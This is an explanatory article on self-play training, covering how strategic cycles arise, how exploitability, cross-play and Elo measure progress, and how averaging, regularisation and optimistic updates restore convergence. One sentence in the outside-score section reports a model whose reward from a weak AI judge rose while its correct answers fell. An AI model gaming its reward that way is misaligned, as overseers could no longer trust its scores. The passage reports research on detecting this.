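# When self-play produces real progress and when it only cycles through strategies

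## Self-play, strategic cycles and how to measure progress

In self-play, a machine-learning system trains against itself, an earlier version of itself, or another system learning at the same time. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward (here, usually for winning) and adjusts itself to make rewarded behaviour more likely. It produced a strong backgammon program in the 1990s and, later, programs stronger than the best human players at chess and Go. Researchers have since applied it to poker, video games and language models.

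Some self-play training runs produce a player that keeps getting stronger. In others, each new version beats the one before it, but the player gets no better overall. Sometimes a very strong player keeps a weakness that a much weaker opponent can exploit. These cases are hard to tell apart because the win rate against the current opponent, which is the easiest number to collect, can look the same in all of them.

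### The training loop

The simplest version goes like this:

1. Start with a player, often one that moves at random.
2. Copy it and freeze the copy, which becomes the opponent.
3. Let the learner play the opponent many times, and adjust it until it wins more often than it loses.
4. Save the improved learner (a saved copy of this kind is a checkpoint), make it the new opponent, and go back to step 3.

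Many systems don't freeze the opponent but update it after every batch of games. Others use older versions as opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) fits these variants into one general procedure. The procedure keeps a population of saved players, draws opponents from it by some rule, trains a new player against them, adds that player to the population, then scores everyone again and revises the rule. If the rule always picks the newest player, the procedure reduces to the simple loop.

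Self-play is attractive mainly because the opponent is always of about the right strength. A beginner and a grandmaster would learn little from playing only each other, because the grandmaster would win every game. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to wrestle, race and take penalty kicks, and called this property of self-play a "perfect curriculum". They also noted that the rules can stay simple, since most of the difficulty comes from the other player.

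The measured advantage can be modest, though. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares training opponents in a card game. In the easiest of three tests, one learning algorithm scored 80.5% after training against its current self, 77.9% after training only against one fixed program, and 75.4% after training against its own older checkpoints. Opponents also don't automatically stay evenly matched. When Bansal and colleagues trained two separate learners, each against the newest version of the other, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training was more stable when each learner faced randomly chosen old versions of its opponent.

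The other attraction is that nobody has to supply examples of good play. This matters most for language models, which have so far learned mainly from human writing. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, argue that high-quality human data is running short and that models will have to generate more of their own experience. Both attractions also apply to oversight. *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposes that AI systems argue against each other before a judge, lists the natural curriculum as one of the scheme's advantages.

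### Rock-paper-scissors as a game

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show every definition at work. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

This game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss and each cell needs only one number. It is also symmetric, meaning that both players have the same options and swapping seats doesn't change the game.

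A mixed strategy chooses among options at random with fixed probabilities, for instance rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response to an opponent is the strategy that does best against that opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option with probability 1/3. If one player chose rock more often than the other options, the other player could gain by choosing paper more often.

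A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The players of a transitive game can be ranked. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ranking because paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors. A set of strategies that beat one another in a ring like this is called a strategic cycle.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proved that every symmetric zero-sum game between two players splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Most games of interest contain some of each. In the cyclic part, each player's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others. Rock-paper-scissors is entirely cyclic because every row of the table above adds up to zero, so no strategy ranks above another. The paper notes that cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or hide information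 from each other, as in poker and the video game StarCraft.

### Exploitability

In a game with cycles, "how good is this player?" has no single answer, because the answer depends on the opponent. One way out is to ask about the worst opponent. Write u(π, σ) for the average payoff of strategy π against strategy σ. For a symmetric zero-sum game the exploitability of σ is then

```
exploitability(σ) = max over all π of u(π, σ)
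```

or, in words, how much a best-responding opponent can win against σ. In rock-paper-scissors it is enough to try the three plain options as attackers, because a mixed attacker only earns an average of what they earn.

| Strategy under attack | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Half rock, a quarter each of paper and scissors | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
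| Uniform (a third each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, paper beats rock half the time (+0.5), loses to scissors a quarter of the time (−0.25) and ties otherwise, for an average of 0.25. No opponent can beat uniform play on average, so its exploitability is zero. The same is true of any equilibrium strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form of exploitability for two-player zero-sum games in which the seats differ. The shortfall for each seat is what optimal play would earn minus what the strategy earns against its best response, and exploitability is the average of the two shortfalls. In rock-paper-scissors, optimal play earns zero from either seat, so the general form reduces to the short form.

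A strategy with zero exploitability may still win little. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing uniformly at random only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while playing paper would win every time. Exploitability is also a poor measure of ordinary strength in a game like chess, where the only results are a win, a draw or a loss. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line that an opponent can force is as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

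Researchers therefore combine several tests, each of which can miss something.

### Win rate against the latest version

Step 3 of the training loop already produces this number, but alone it provides almost no evidence of progress. Suppose a learner switches from always playing rock to always playing paper, then to always playing scissors, and then back to rock. At each step it wins every game against its predecessor, yet its exploitability stays at 1 throughout.

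Balduzzi and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption in self-play that a player that beats the previous version also beats all earlier ones. This holds in transitive games. In other games, a learner can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another, and testing against only one opponent will not show this.

### Cross-play between checkpoints

The obvious fix is cross-play, which brings back old opponents by matching checkpoints from different points in training. The matches are usually laid out in a grid with one cell per pairing.

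The idea comes from research on coevolution in the 1990s. Researchers bred two populations of simulated creatures or robots, such as predators and prey, and scored each population by its success against the other. They hoped for an arms race, but the scores were hard to interpret. A flat score could mean that neither side was improving or that both were improving at the same rate. Biologists call the second case the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in place. A rising score was no easier to interpret, because the opponents had changed in the meantime. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, describe graphs of such scores over time as "effectively meaningless".

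In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who were evolving pursuers and evaders with neural-network controllers, proposed a way to expose improvement that exists only relative to the current opponent. After a run, the best individual of each generation plays the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one, and the results are plotted as a shaded grid. These grids are known as CIAO plots (for "current individual versus ancestral opponents"). Cliff and Miller expected steady progress to appear as a smooth gradation, with the oldest opponents losing most heavily. They expected cycling to appear as diagonal bands, because a player would beat its recent opponents but lose to some older ones.

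Real plots were messier than the ideal ones. Cartlidge and Bullock tested the method on rock-paper-scissors, where they could inspect the strategies directly. When each player was just three probabilities, the two populations went through a full cycle in about 45 generations, and the bands appeared. When the players were small state machines that could react to the opponent's last move, the cycling became irregular and the plot broke up into a patchwork they call tartan. The plot was also tartan when they switched selection off, so that the populations drifted at random. Of 22 published plots they found, 10 were tartan, 8 showed progress, 4 showed no progress, and none had regular bands. Without inspecting the strategies themselves, readers therefore could not tell cycling from drift in a good share of the published evidence.

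Even a clean plot is incomplete evidence of progress, because all the opponents come from one lineage. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon describe a predator-and-prey experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano. Players that had trained against both past and current champions became better at beating their own ancestral opponents, but in some match-ups they lost to players that had trained without the past champions. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) distinguish local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against earlier ones) and global progress (against all possible opponents). They estimate global progress using opponents from independent training runs, which the player has never met.

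The number of matches in a full grid grows with the square of the number of checkpoints. Miconi and Channon kept only every tenth generation out of 500, which cut the number of matches a hundredfold and still showed the long-term trend.

### A freshly trained attacker

Computing exact exploitability requires searching the whole game. This is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version, which has about 10^160. Researchers can instead freeze the player and train a new opponent to beat it. Because the frozen player no longer changes, this is an ordinary single-player learning problem, and standard reinforcement learning applies.

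The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might win more. The true value can be much higher. Timbers and colleagues tested their attacker on simple poker strategies whose exploitability was known. It found 98.9% of the true value against a strategy that plays at random, but only 69% against one that always calls. An older method that uses hand-written poker knowledge found 65% against the random strategy and 99% against the one that always calls. In chess, their attacker beat an early checkpoint of a self-trained program but failed against later ones. Timbers and colleagues favour the explanation that the attacker never won a game against the later checkpoints and so had nothing to learn from, though those checkpoints may also have been hard to exploit.

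The test is still very informative when used on a series of checkpoints. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly by self-play at a reduced form of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. In the three-player game, fresh attackers won about 1 unit per round from an early checkpoint and about 0.25 from later ones, where winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2. A learner that was only cycling through strategies would not produce that decline. The remaining 0.25 is a lower bound on how much an attacker could win, although an attacker with a network several times larger did no better.

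### A score from outside the game

The last test compares the system with something the training did not create, such as human experts, fixed programs, or questions with known answers. It can detect a failure that no contest inside the training can reveal. For example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge as the only source of reward. Without a critic to argue back, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell.

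A score against outside opponents depends heavily on which opponents are chosen, as Solly's results at the smallest two-player game show. Over 1,000 hands against each opponent, it won $19 per 100 hands from GPT-4.1 and $9 from OpenAI's o3, but lost $12 to a trained attacker. Against elite human players it lost $4 per 100 hands with a standard error of $10, so 100 hands were too few to tell who was better.

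Strong opponents can be poor tests for a different reason. Timbers and colleagues matched a weak self-taught agent at Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, against a program very close to equilibrium. The program won 0.72 per game, about 30% of what a best response would have won. The match greatly understated the agent's weakness because an equilibrium strategy avoids losses but does not target an opponent's mistakes.

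Many tasks have no standard for measuring progress. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, most self-play research on language models so far concerns subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

### Three outcomes

Taken together the tests separate three outcomes, here in idealised form.

| Outcome | Latest version | Older checkpoints | Fresh attacker | Outside score |
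|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | Learner wins | Learner wins, most easily against the oldest | Wins less and less | Rises |
| Cycling | Learner wins | Learner loses to some | Wins as much as before | Stalls or wanders |
| Strength with a lasting weakness | Learner wins | Learner wins | Keeps winning, perhaps cheaply | High |

A single run can move from one row to another. Nolfi and Pagliuca report that the early experiments with competing robots typically began with true progress, then fell into cycles in which the robots abandoned and rediscovered the same strategies. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the same risk in modern self-play as forgetting, where the agent loses its ability to beat earlier versions of itself. But in 40 later predator-and-prey robot runs, Nolfi and Pagliuca found long-term global progress with all four training methods they compared,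 though only one method improved in every phase.

Steady progress and strength with a lasting weakness are the hardest rows to tell apart. They differ mainly in the attacker column, and an attack may fail only because the attacker is poor. One of the best predators from those 40 runs caught most prey but spun harmlessly on the spot when one particular prey moved back and forth in front of it.

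## Why beating the last version leads nowhere in rock-paper-scissors

Whether self-play can make steady progress depends partly on the game. The theorem of Balduzzi and colleagues, which splits every symmetric zero-sum game into a transitive and a cyclic part, makes this precise. Write φ(v, w) for the payoff to player v against player w, where a player is a whole trained system, such as one setting of a neural network's weights. Then

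```
φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)
```

The function f gives each player a rating, and the transitive part of the payoff is the difference between the two players' ratings. The cyclic part c averages to zero for every player over all opponents.

Let f(v) be v's average payoff against all players. One player's gain is another's loss, so f averages to zero over all players. The average of f(v) − f(w) over all opponents w is therefore f(v). Since this is v's entire average payoff, c, the rest of the payoff, must average to zero.

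Suppose A beats B by 4, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. If we count each strategy's tie with itself, A averages (0 + 4 − 1)/3 = 1, B averages 0, and C averages −1.

| Pairing | Payoff | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B against C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C against A | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The last column is rock-paper-scissors played for a stake of 3. C has the lowest rating but still beats A, because the cyclic part is larger than the difference between their ratings.

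The split between transitive and cyclic parts depends on which opponents are in the pool, because a strategy's rating is its average result against them. When the pool holds one each of rock, paper and scissors, all three have a rating of 0 and the game has no transitive part. Adding a second scissors raises rock's rating to 0.25 and lowers paper's to −0.25.

### What self-play assumes

In a purely transitive game, training against one fixed opponent would work as well as self-play. Swapping one opponent for another only alters the constant f(w), so the same changes to v improve it whoever the opponent is.

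Self-play is useful in a slightly different kind of game, where the payoff still depends only on the players' ratings but is a probability of winning. The Elo system used in chess models games this way, with the chance of winning as an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings. The curve is steepest when the players are equal and nearly flat when their strengths are very different, so a learner improves most by playing evenly matched opponents.

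In the cyclic part, by contrast, whether a change is an improvement depends on the opponent. The learner sees only its total payoff against the newest version, so it can't tell a gain in the rating f from a gain in the cyclic part c. Self-play relies on the unstated assumption that beating the previous version means beating all earlier ones, which amounts to assuming that the gains come from f.

### The disc game

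Balduzzi and colleagues offer a purely cyclic game that a learner can move through smoothly. Each player is a point in a disc, with coordinates (v1, v2), and the payoff is

```
φ(v, w) = v1·w2 − v2·w1
```

Suppose each player is a point on a disc. The first player's payoff against the second is the product of their distances from the centre, times the sine of the angle from the first to the second, measured anticlockwise. A player therefore beats any opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to any less than half a turn clockwise, so three players spaced evenly on a circle around the centre form rock-paper-scissors. The player at the centre ties with everyone and is the equilibrium.

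On a disc of radius 1, where each point is a strategy, the best response to a strategy w lies on the rim, a quarter turn clockwise from w. Its payoff against w equals w's distance from the centre. That distance is therefore w's exploitability, the most any opponent can win against it.

Now let a learner improve by gradient steps, which means moving a little in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. Against a frozen copy of itself, that direction is (v2, −v1), at right angles to its own position. With a step size of 0.1 the update is

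```
new v1 = v1 + 0.1·v2
new v2 = v2 − 0.1·v1
```

Each step turns the player clockwise by about 5.7 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 0.1). It also increases the player's distance from the centre by about 0.5% (a factor of √1.01), because a straight step along the tangent of a circle ends slightly outside the circle. The table shows the path of a player that starts 0.2 from the centre.

| Step | Payoff against previous version | Payoff against first version | Exploitability |
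|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.201 |
| 16 | 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.217 |
| 32 | 0.005 | −0.002 | 0.235 |
| 48 | 0.006 | −0.051 | 0.254 |
| 64 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.275 |

Every version beats the one before it, and the margin grows. At step 32, the player has turned more than 180 degrees and starts losing to its first version. It starts beating that version again at step 64, after a full turn. Exploitability rises until the player reaches the rim, after 324 steps and about five turns. There it can get no worse, but it keeps circling.

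Rock-paper-scissors behaves like the disc game under gradient self-play. A mixed strategy shifts from favouring rock to favouring paper, then scissors, then rock again, and its probabilities move further from one third each with every step. These deviations from one third follow the same equations as the disc game, with steps √3 times as large, until one of the probabilities reaches zero.

### Averaging over history

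One fix is to respond to everything the opponent has done so far, not just its latest version. George Brown published the oldest method of this kind, fictitious play, in 1951. In each round, both players count their opponent's past moves, treat the counts as a mixed strategy, and play the best response to it. Each player's resulting strategy is the average of all their moves.

Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players each choose the best response to all of the other's past moves, breaking ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They then always make the same move. In round 1 there is no history, so both play rock. Paper is the best response to rock, so both play paper in round 2. Paper is still a best response in rounds 3 and 4. Against the resulting history of one rock and three papers, rock would have scored −3, paper 1 and scissors 2, so both play scissors in round 5.

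*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the whole pattern, with runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

| Rounds | Move | Total rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| 5–9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 0.22 |
| 10–16 | Rock | 8, 3, 5 | 0.19 |
| 17–25 | Paper | 8, 12, 5 | 0.16 |
| 26–36 | Scissors | 8, 12, 16 | 0.11 |

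The average frequency of each move approaches one third. After 900 rounds the totals are 280, 300 and 320, and the exploitability of the average is 0.022. But the moves themselves repeat the same cycle forever, in longer and longer runs, and an opponent who knew the next move could win every round.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this works in every two-player zero-sum game, meaning that the exploitability of the averages goes to zero. But for a game with m options for one player and n for the other, her proof implies only that the exploitability after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten options each, halving that bound takes 2^18 (about 262,000) times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a much better rate of t^(−1/2), which rock-paper-scissors achieves. At that rate, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

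The conjecture is false. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), found a slower case, but it required ties to be broken in the most harmful way. Wang removed that requirement with a ten-option game in which no ties occur after the first round and the rate is t^(−1/3). The game joins three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in one copy undoes progress in the others.

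*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then built a family of such games, starting from rock-paper-scissors, with a computer-checked proof. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, the family includes a game with (k+1)² − 5 options per player in which exploitability falls as t^(−1/k). At k = 8, each player has 76 options, and halving the exploitability takes 256 times as many rounds. Robinson's guarantee still holds, but no single power of t bounds the convergence rate across all games.

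Progress is slow partly because each run of the same move carries the average strategy past the equilibrium before the best response changes. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, reduce this overshoot by having each player work out the opponent's next best response and add it to the history before responding. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, but each round requires computing twice as many best responses.

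Robinson's theorem also requires a zero-sum game. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts.

Averaging strategies is difficult in practice with neural networks, because averaging the moves of a thousand checkpoints is not the same as averaging their weights. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* that an exact average requires storing a separate model at every iteration. The usual approximation is population training, which keeps a set of past players as opponents.

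### Regret

Fictitious play is one of many procedures whose average converges. The general explanation uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single strategy throughout:

```
regret after T rounds = (total payoff of the best fixed strategy, in hindsight)
                        − (total payoff the player actually earned)
```

Every game in the first nine rounds of the table above was a tie, so each player earned 0. Always playing rock against those nine moves would have earned 2 (five wins over scissors and three losses to paper). The regret is therefore 2, or 0.22 per round, which equals the exploitability of the average strategy.

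That match is no accident. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average strategies, and let u be the payoff to the first player. Then

```
regret per round, player 1 = (max over x of u(x, ȳ)) − average payoff
regret per round, player 2 = average payoff − (min over y of u(x̄, y))
sum of the two             = (max over x of u(x, ȳ)) − (min over y of u(x̄, y))
```

When the two players' regrets per round are added together, the payoffs they earned cancel because the game is zero-sum, and the sum equals the combined exploitability of their average strategies. If both players' regret per round goes to zero, their average strategies therefore converge to equilibrium.

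Low regret does not guarantee that a player's latest strategy settles down. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) showed this in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* for a large family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". A player using such a rule adds up what each option would have earned so far, then picks the mixed strategy that maximises this total minus a penalty for straying from an even mix. In continuous time, regret per unit of time falls in proportion to 1/t whatever the opponent does, which is about as good as regret gets. Yet when both players use these rules in a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every option, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often.

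The proof uses two facts. First, a certain measure of distance from the equilibrium stays constant during learning, so play can neither approach the equilibrium nor move away from it. Second, a cloud of nearby starting points keeps its volume as it moves, so the runs cannot all converge on one point. A theorem Henri Poincaré published in 1890 then implies that almost all runs return close to where they started. In the disc game, the simplest case, the 0.5% growth disappears with infinitely small steps and the player moves in a perfect circle. These rules circle in games that need mixing, but they converge when the only equilibrium is a single fixed option for each player.

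With steps of ordinary size the player spirals outwards, but the average can still be good. In the disc game each step is 0.1 times the player's position, turned by a quarter turn. Adding up the steps shows that the average of the first T versions lies at

```
(distance between version T and the first version) / (0.1·T)
```

from the centre. After 63 steps, almost one full turn, the newest version in the earlier example is 0.274 from the centre, while the average of the 63 versions before it is 0.012 away.

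*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a family of generalised rock-paper-scissors games. When both players start from the same point, gradient learning with a large constant step keeps total regret after T rounds to order √T for almost all such points, so the average strategy converges. Large steps make the players cycle through the options in a regular order, and the proof uses this regularity to limit how fast regret can grow.

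### A pull towards the centre

An average is of little use to someone who wants to deploy the newest checkpoint. Another fix, regularisation, makes the latest strategy itself converge by reducing the reward when the player strays from a reference strategy. "Follow the regularised leader" also uses a penalty, but only to smooth each choice. The penalty never enters the rewards that the player adds up, so players using this method can still cycle.

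In the disc game, take the centre as the reference and charge each player a/2 times its squared distance from it, where a is the strength of the pull. If each player also receives the opponent's penalty as a bonus, the payoff becomes

```
φ(v, w) − (a/2)·|v|² + (a/2)·|w|²
```

where |v| is v's distance from the centre. The two added terms have the form f(v) − f(w). Regularisation has given a purely cyclic game a transitive part, with the highest rating at the centre.

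The gradient step now includes an extra push of a·v towards the centre. For step size s,

```
new v1 = (1 − s·a)·v1 + s·v2
new v2 = (1 − s·a)·v2 − s·v1
```

Squaring and adding the two lines cancels the cross terms and leaves

```
|new v|² = [(1 − s·a)² + s²]·|v|²
```

The player approaches the centre when the bracket is below 1. Expanding it gives 1 − 2sa + s²(1 + a²), so the condition is

```
s < 2a / (1 + a²)
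```

With no pull, the limit on step size is zero, so no step size works. With a = 0.1, the limit is about 0.198, which allows a step of 0.1. The player's distance from equilibrium then shrinks by about 0.5% per step, instead of growing by 0.5% as it did without the pull, and halves every 140 steps or so. The pull outweighs the outward drift at small step sizes because the pull is proportional to the step size s, while the drift is proportional to s².

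So far the reference has been the equilibrium itself, which in a real game nobody knows in advance. Suppose the pull is towards some other point at distance d from the centre. Setting the update to zero shows that the player comes to rest at distance

```
d·a / √(1 + a²)
```

from the centre. With a = 0.1 this is about a tenth of d. A weaker pull leaves a smaller error but requires smaller steps and takes longer.

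The same shift appears in a biased rock-paper-scissors that Abe and colleagues use as a test, where rock's win over scissors is worth 3 points and the other wins are worth 1. At equilibrium, each player chooses paper 60% of the time and rock and scissors 20% each. Pulling both players towards an even mix with any fixed strength above zero moves the solution away from this equilibrium. In their runs, plain gradient learning circled the equilibrium, while learning with a strong pull converged to a point far from it.

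There are at least two ways to remove the error. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) solve the penalised game, make its solution the new reference, and repeat. They prove that the solutions converge to the equilibrium of the original game. In the disc game with a = 0.1, each repetition cuts the remaining distance to the equilibrium to about a tenth. Methods for large games with hidden information build on this idea.

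Abe and colleagues instead penalise only one player. If the pull is weaker than a threshold that depends on the game, the penalised player's solution is exactly an equilibrium strategy of the original game. In their biased example, this holds for strengths below 2.5. Their convergence proof, for players who update in turn, requires a step size of at most a/(a² + N²), where N measures the size of the payoffs. For N = 1, this is half the limit derived above for the disc game.

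### Optimistic updates

A third way to make the latest strategy converge needs no reference. An optimistic learner forecasts the opponent's next strategy by assuming that the last change will repeat, then responds to that forecast. In the disc game the opponent is about to turn clockwise, so the best direction against the forecast also turns slightly clockwise and points a little inwards. This acts much like a pull towards the centre with strength equal to the step size. At a step size of 0.1, the player's distance from the centre shrinks by about 0.5% per step. Because the inward push comes from the game itself, the player settles at the true equilibrium.

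In 1980, L. D. Popov proved that the latest strategy converges under this update if the step size is below 1/(3L), where L bounds how quickly the gradient can change. In the disc game L is 1, so any step size below 1/3 works. Orabona (2026) reports in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* that later researchers proved weaker results without knowing of Popov's. Orabona also extended the guarantee to a popular variant that multiplies each option's probability by a factor depending on its payoff.

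*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) compares the plain and optimistic rules in harmonic games, where the suitably weighted gains and losses from changing one's move always cancel out. These include rock-paper-scissors and every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all options. Under mild conditions, the optimistic rule's distance from equilibrium shrinks exponentially. The paper also proves that in a large subclass of these games, the plain rule moves play away from equilibrium exponentially until it nears the edge of the strategy space.

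The exponential rate depends on the game, and in some games it is tiny. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that no single bound on the time the multiplicative variant needs holds for all two-player zero-sum games. In large games, a learner has to estimate its gradient from sampled play, and Abe and colleagues report that the resulting noise can stop optimistic methods from converging. Researchers working on large games and on fine-tuning language models have often used payoff penalties instead of optimistic methods.

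## Why self-play kept improving at chess and Go

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, used none of these remedies. It always trained against its newest version, without averaging over old opponents or being pulled towards a reference strategy. It still became stronger than the best existing programs at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), partly because of how it learns and partly because of the games themselves.

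### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. It starts with random weights, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats four steps:

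1. For each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position to the edge of what the search has explored, where the network evaluates the new position. The simulations favour moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, or that few simulations have tried.
2. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move. These counts, as proportions, are the search result π, and the program picks its actual move with those probabilities.
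3. The same network plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the result z.
4. For every position in the game, training pulls p towards π and v towards z.

In one formula, training reduces

```
loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a) + c·|θ|²
```

where the sum runs over moves a. The first term penalises wrong forecasts, the second is smallest when p equals π, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small.

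Suppose the network gives a 40% probability to a move that loses the queen two moves later. Simulations that try the move reach the capture, so its average result falls and later simulations choose other moves. The move might end up with 2% of the visits, and training then lowers the network's probability from 40% towards 2%. The next search starts from a better first guess. Losing a queen for nothing is bad against almost any opponent, so this kind of correction makes the network stronger in general, not just against its latest version.

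In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, a new network replaced the old one only if it won 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped this check. Its chess training took 44 million games and nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, and it overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours. The finished program won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Against the shogi champion Elmo, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. Programmers had built both opponents with hand-written knowledge, so these matches tested AlphaZero against opponents from outside its training. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

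### Positions with a fixed value

Chess and Go are games of full information, in which players move in turn and see everything. Every position therefore has a true value, the result if both sides play perfectly from there on. In principle, anyone can calculate it by working backwards from finished games:

```
value(position) = max over moves of −value(position after the move)
```

A position's value is given from the view of the player about to move, so its sign flips with each turn. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A pile of one or two is a win for the player to move. A pile of three is a loss, because either move leaves the opponent a winning pile. Piles of four and five are wins, because the player can leave three.

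With four stones, taking one is the right move against every opponent, even one who expects it. An optimal player of a full-information game therefore never needs to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the value of playing rock depends on how often the opponent plays paper. The learning rules that cycled endlessly in the last section did so in games where optimal play requires randomising.

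Nobody has calculated the value of chess, meaning its result under perfect play, though experts generally believe it is a draw. AlphaZero's forecast v only approximates a position's value, because AlphaZero learns it from games between imperfect players. If both sides misjudge a type of position in the same way, their games may never expose the mistake. Full information gives each position a fixed value but doesn't guarantee that self-play will find it, and superhuman Go programs still lose to some weak opponents that exploit their mistakes.

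It also does not rule out cycles among imperfect players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that Go contains a cycle at least 2^1000 strategies long. Each strategy encodes an identity number in the order in which it fills its half of the board. It reads the opponent's number in the same way, then looks up in a shared table which of them should win, and the designated loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including a very long cycle. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such identities. Nobody plays like this, but the proof shows that seeing the whole board does not make a game transitive.

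### What an Elo rating cannot represent

Silver and colleagues charted AlphaZero's progress with Elo ratings, calculated from a tournament between its checkpoints and an outside program. The system gives each player one number R and predicts

```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))
```

Equal ratings mean a 50% chance, a lead of 200 points about 76%, and a lead of 400 about 91%. After each game the ratings change by

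```
new R_A = R_A + K·(S − P(A beats B))
```

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

No set of ratings fits a ring in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 147 points, so A would have to be 147 points above B, B 147 above C, and C 147 above A, which would put A 441 points above itself. The ratings that the system settles on depend on who plays whom.

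| Matches played | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C | Predicted chance that A beats C | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairings equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 30% |
| Only A–B and B–C | 147 | 0 | −147 | 84% | 30% |

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever the true win probabilities do not fit the Elo formula, at least two match schedules lead to different final ratings.

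The second row of the table shows what happens when a researcher matches each checkpoint only with its predecessor. A learner that switches from C to B to A and back to C gains 147 points at every step, so its second C is rated 441 points above its first, although the two are identical. An Elo curve is evidence of progress only if the matches also include distant checkpoints or outside opponents.

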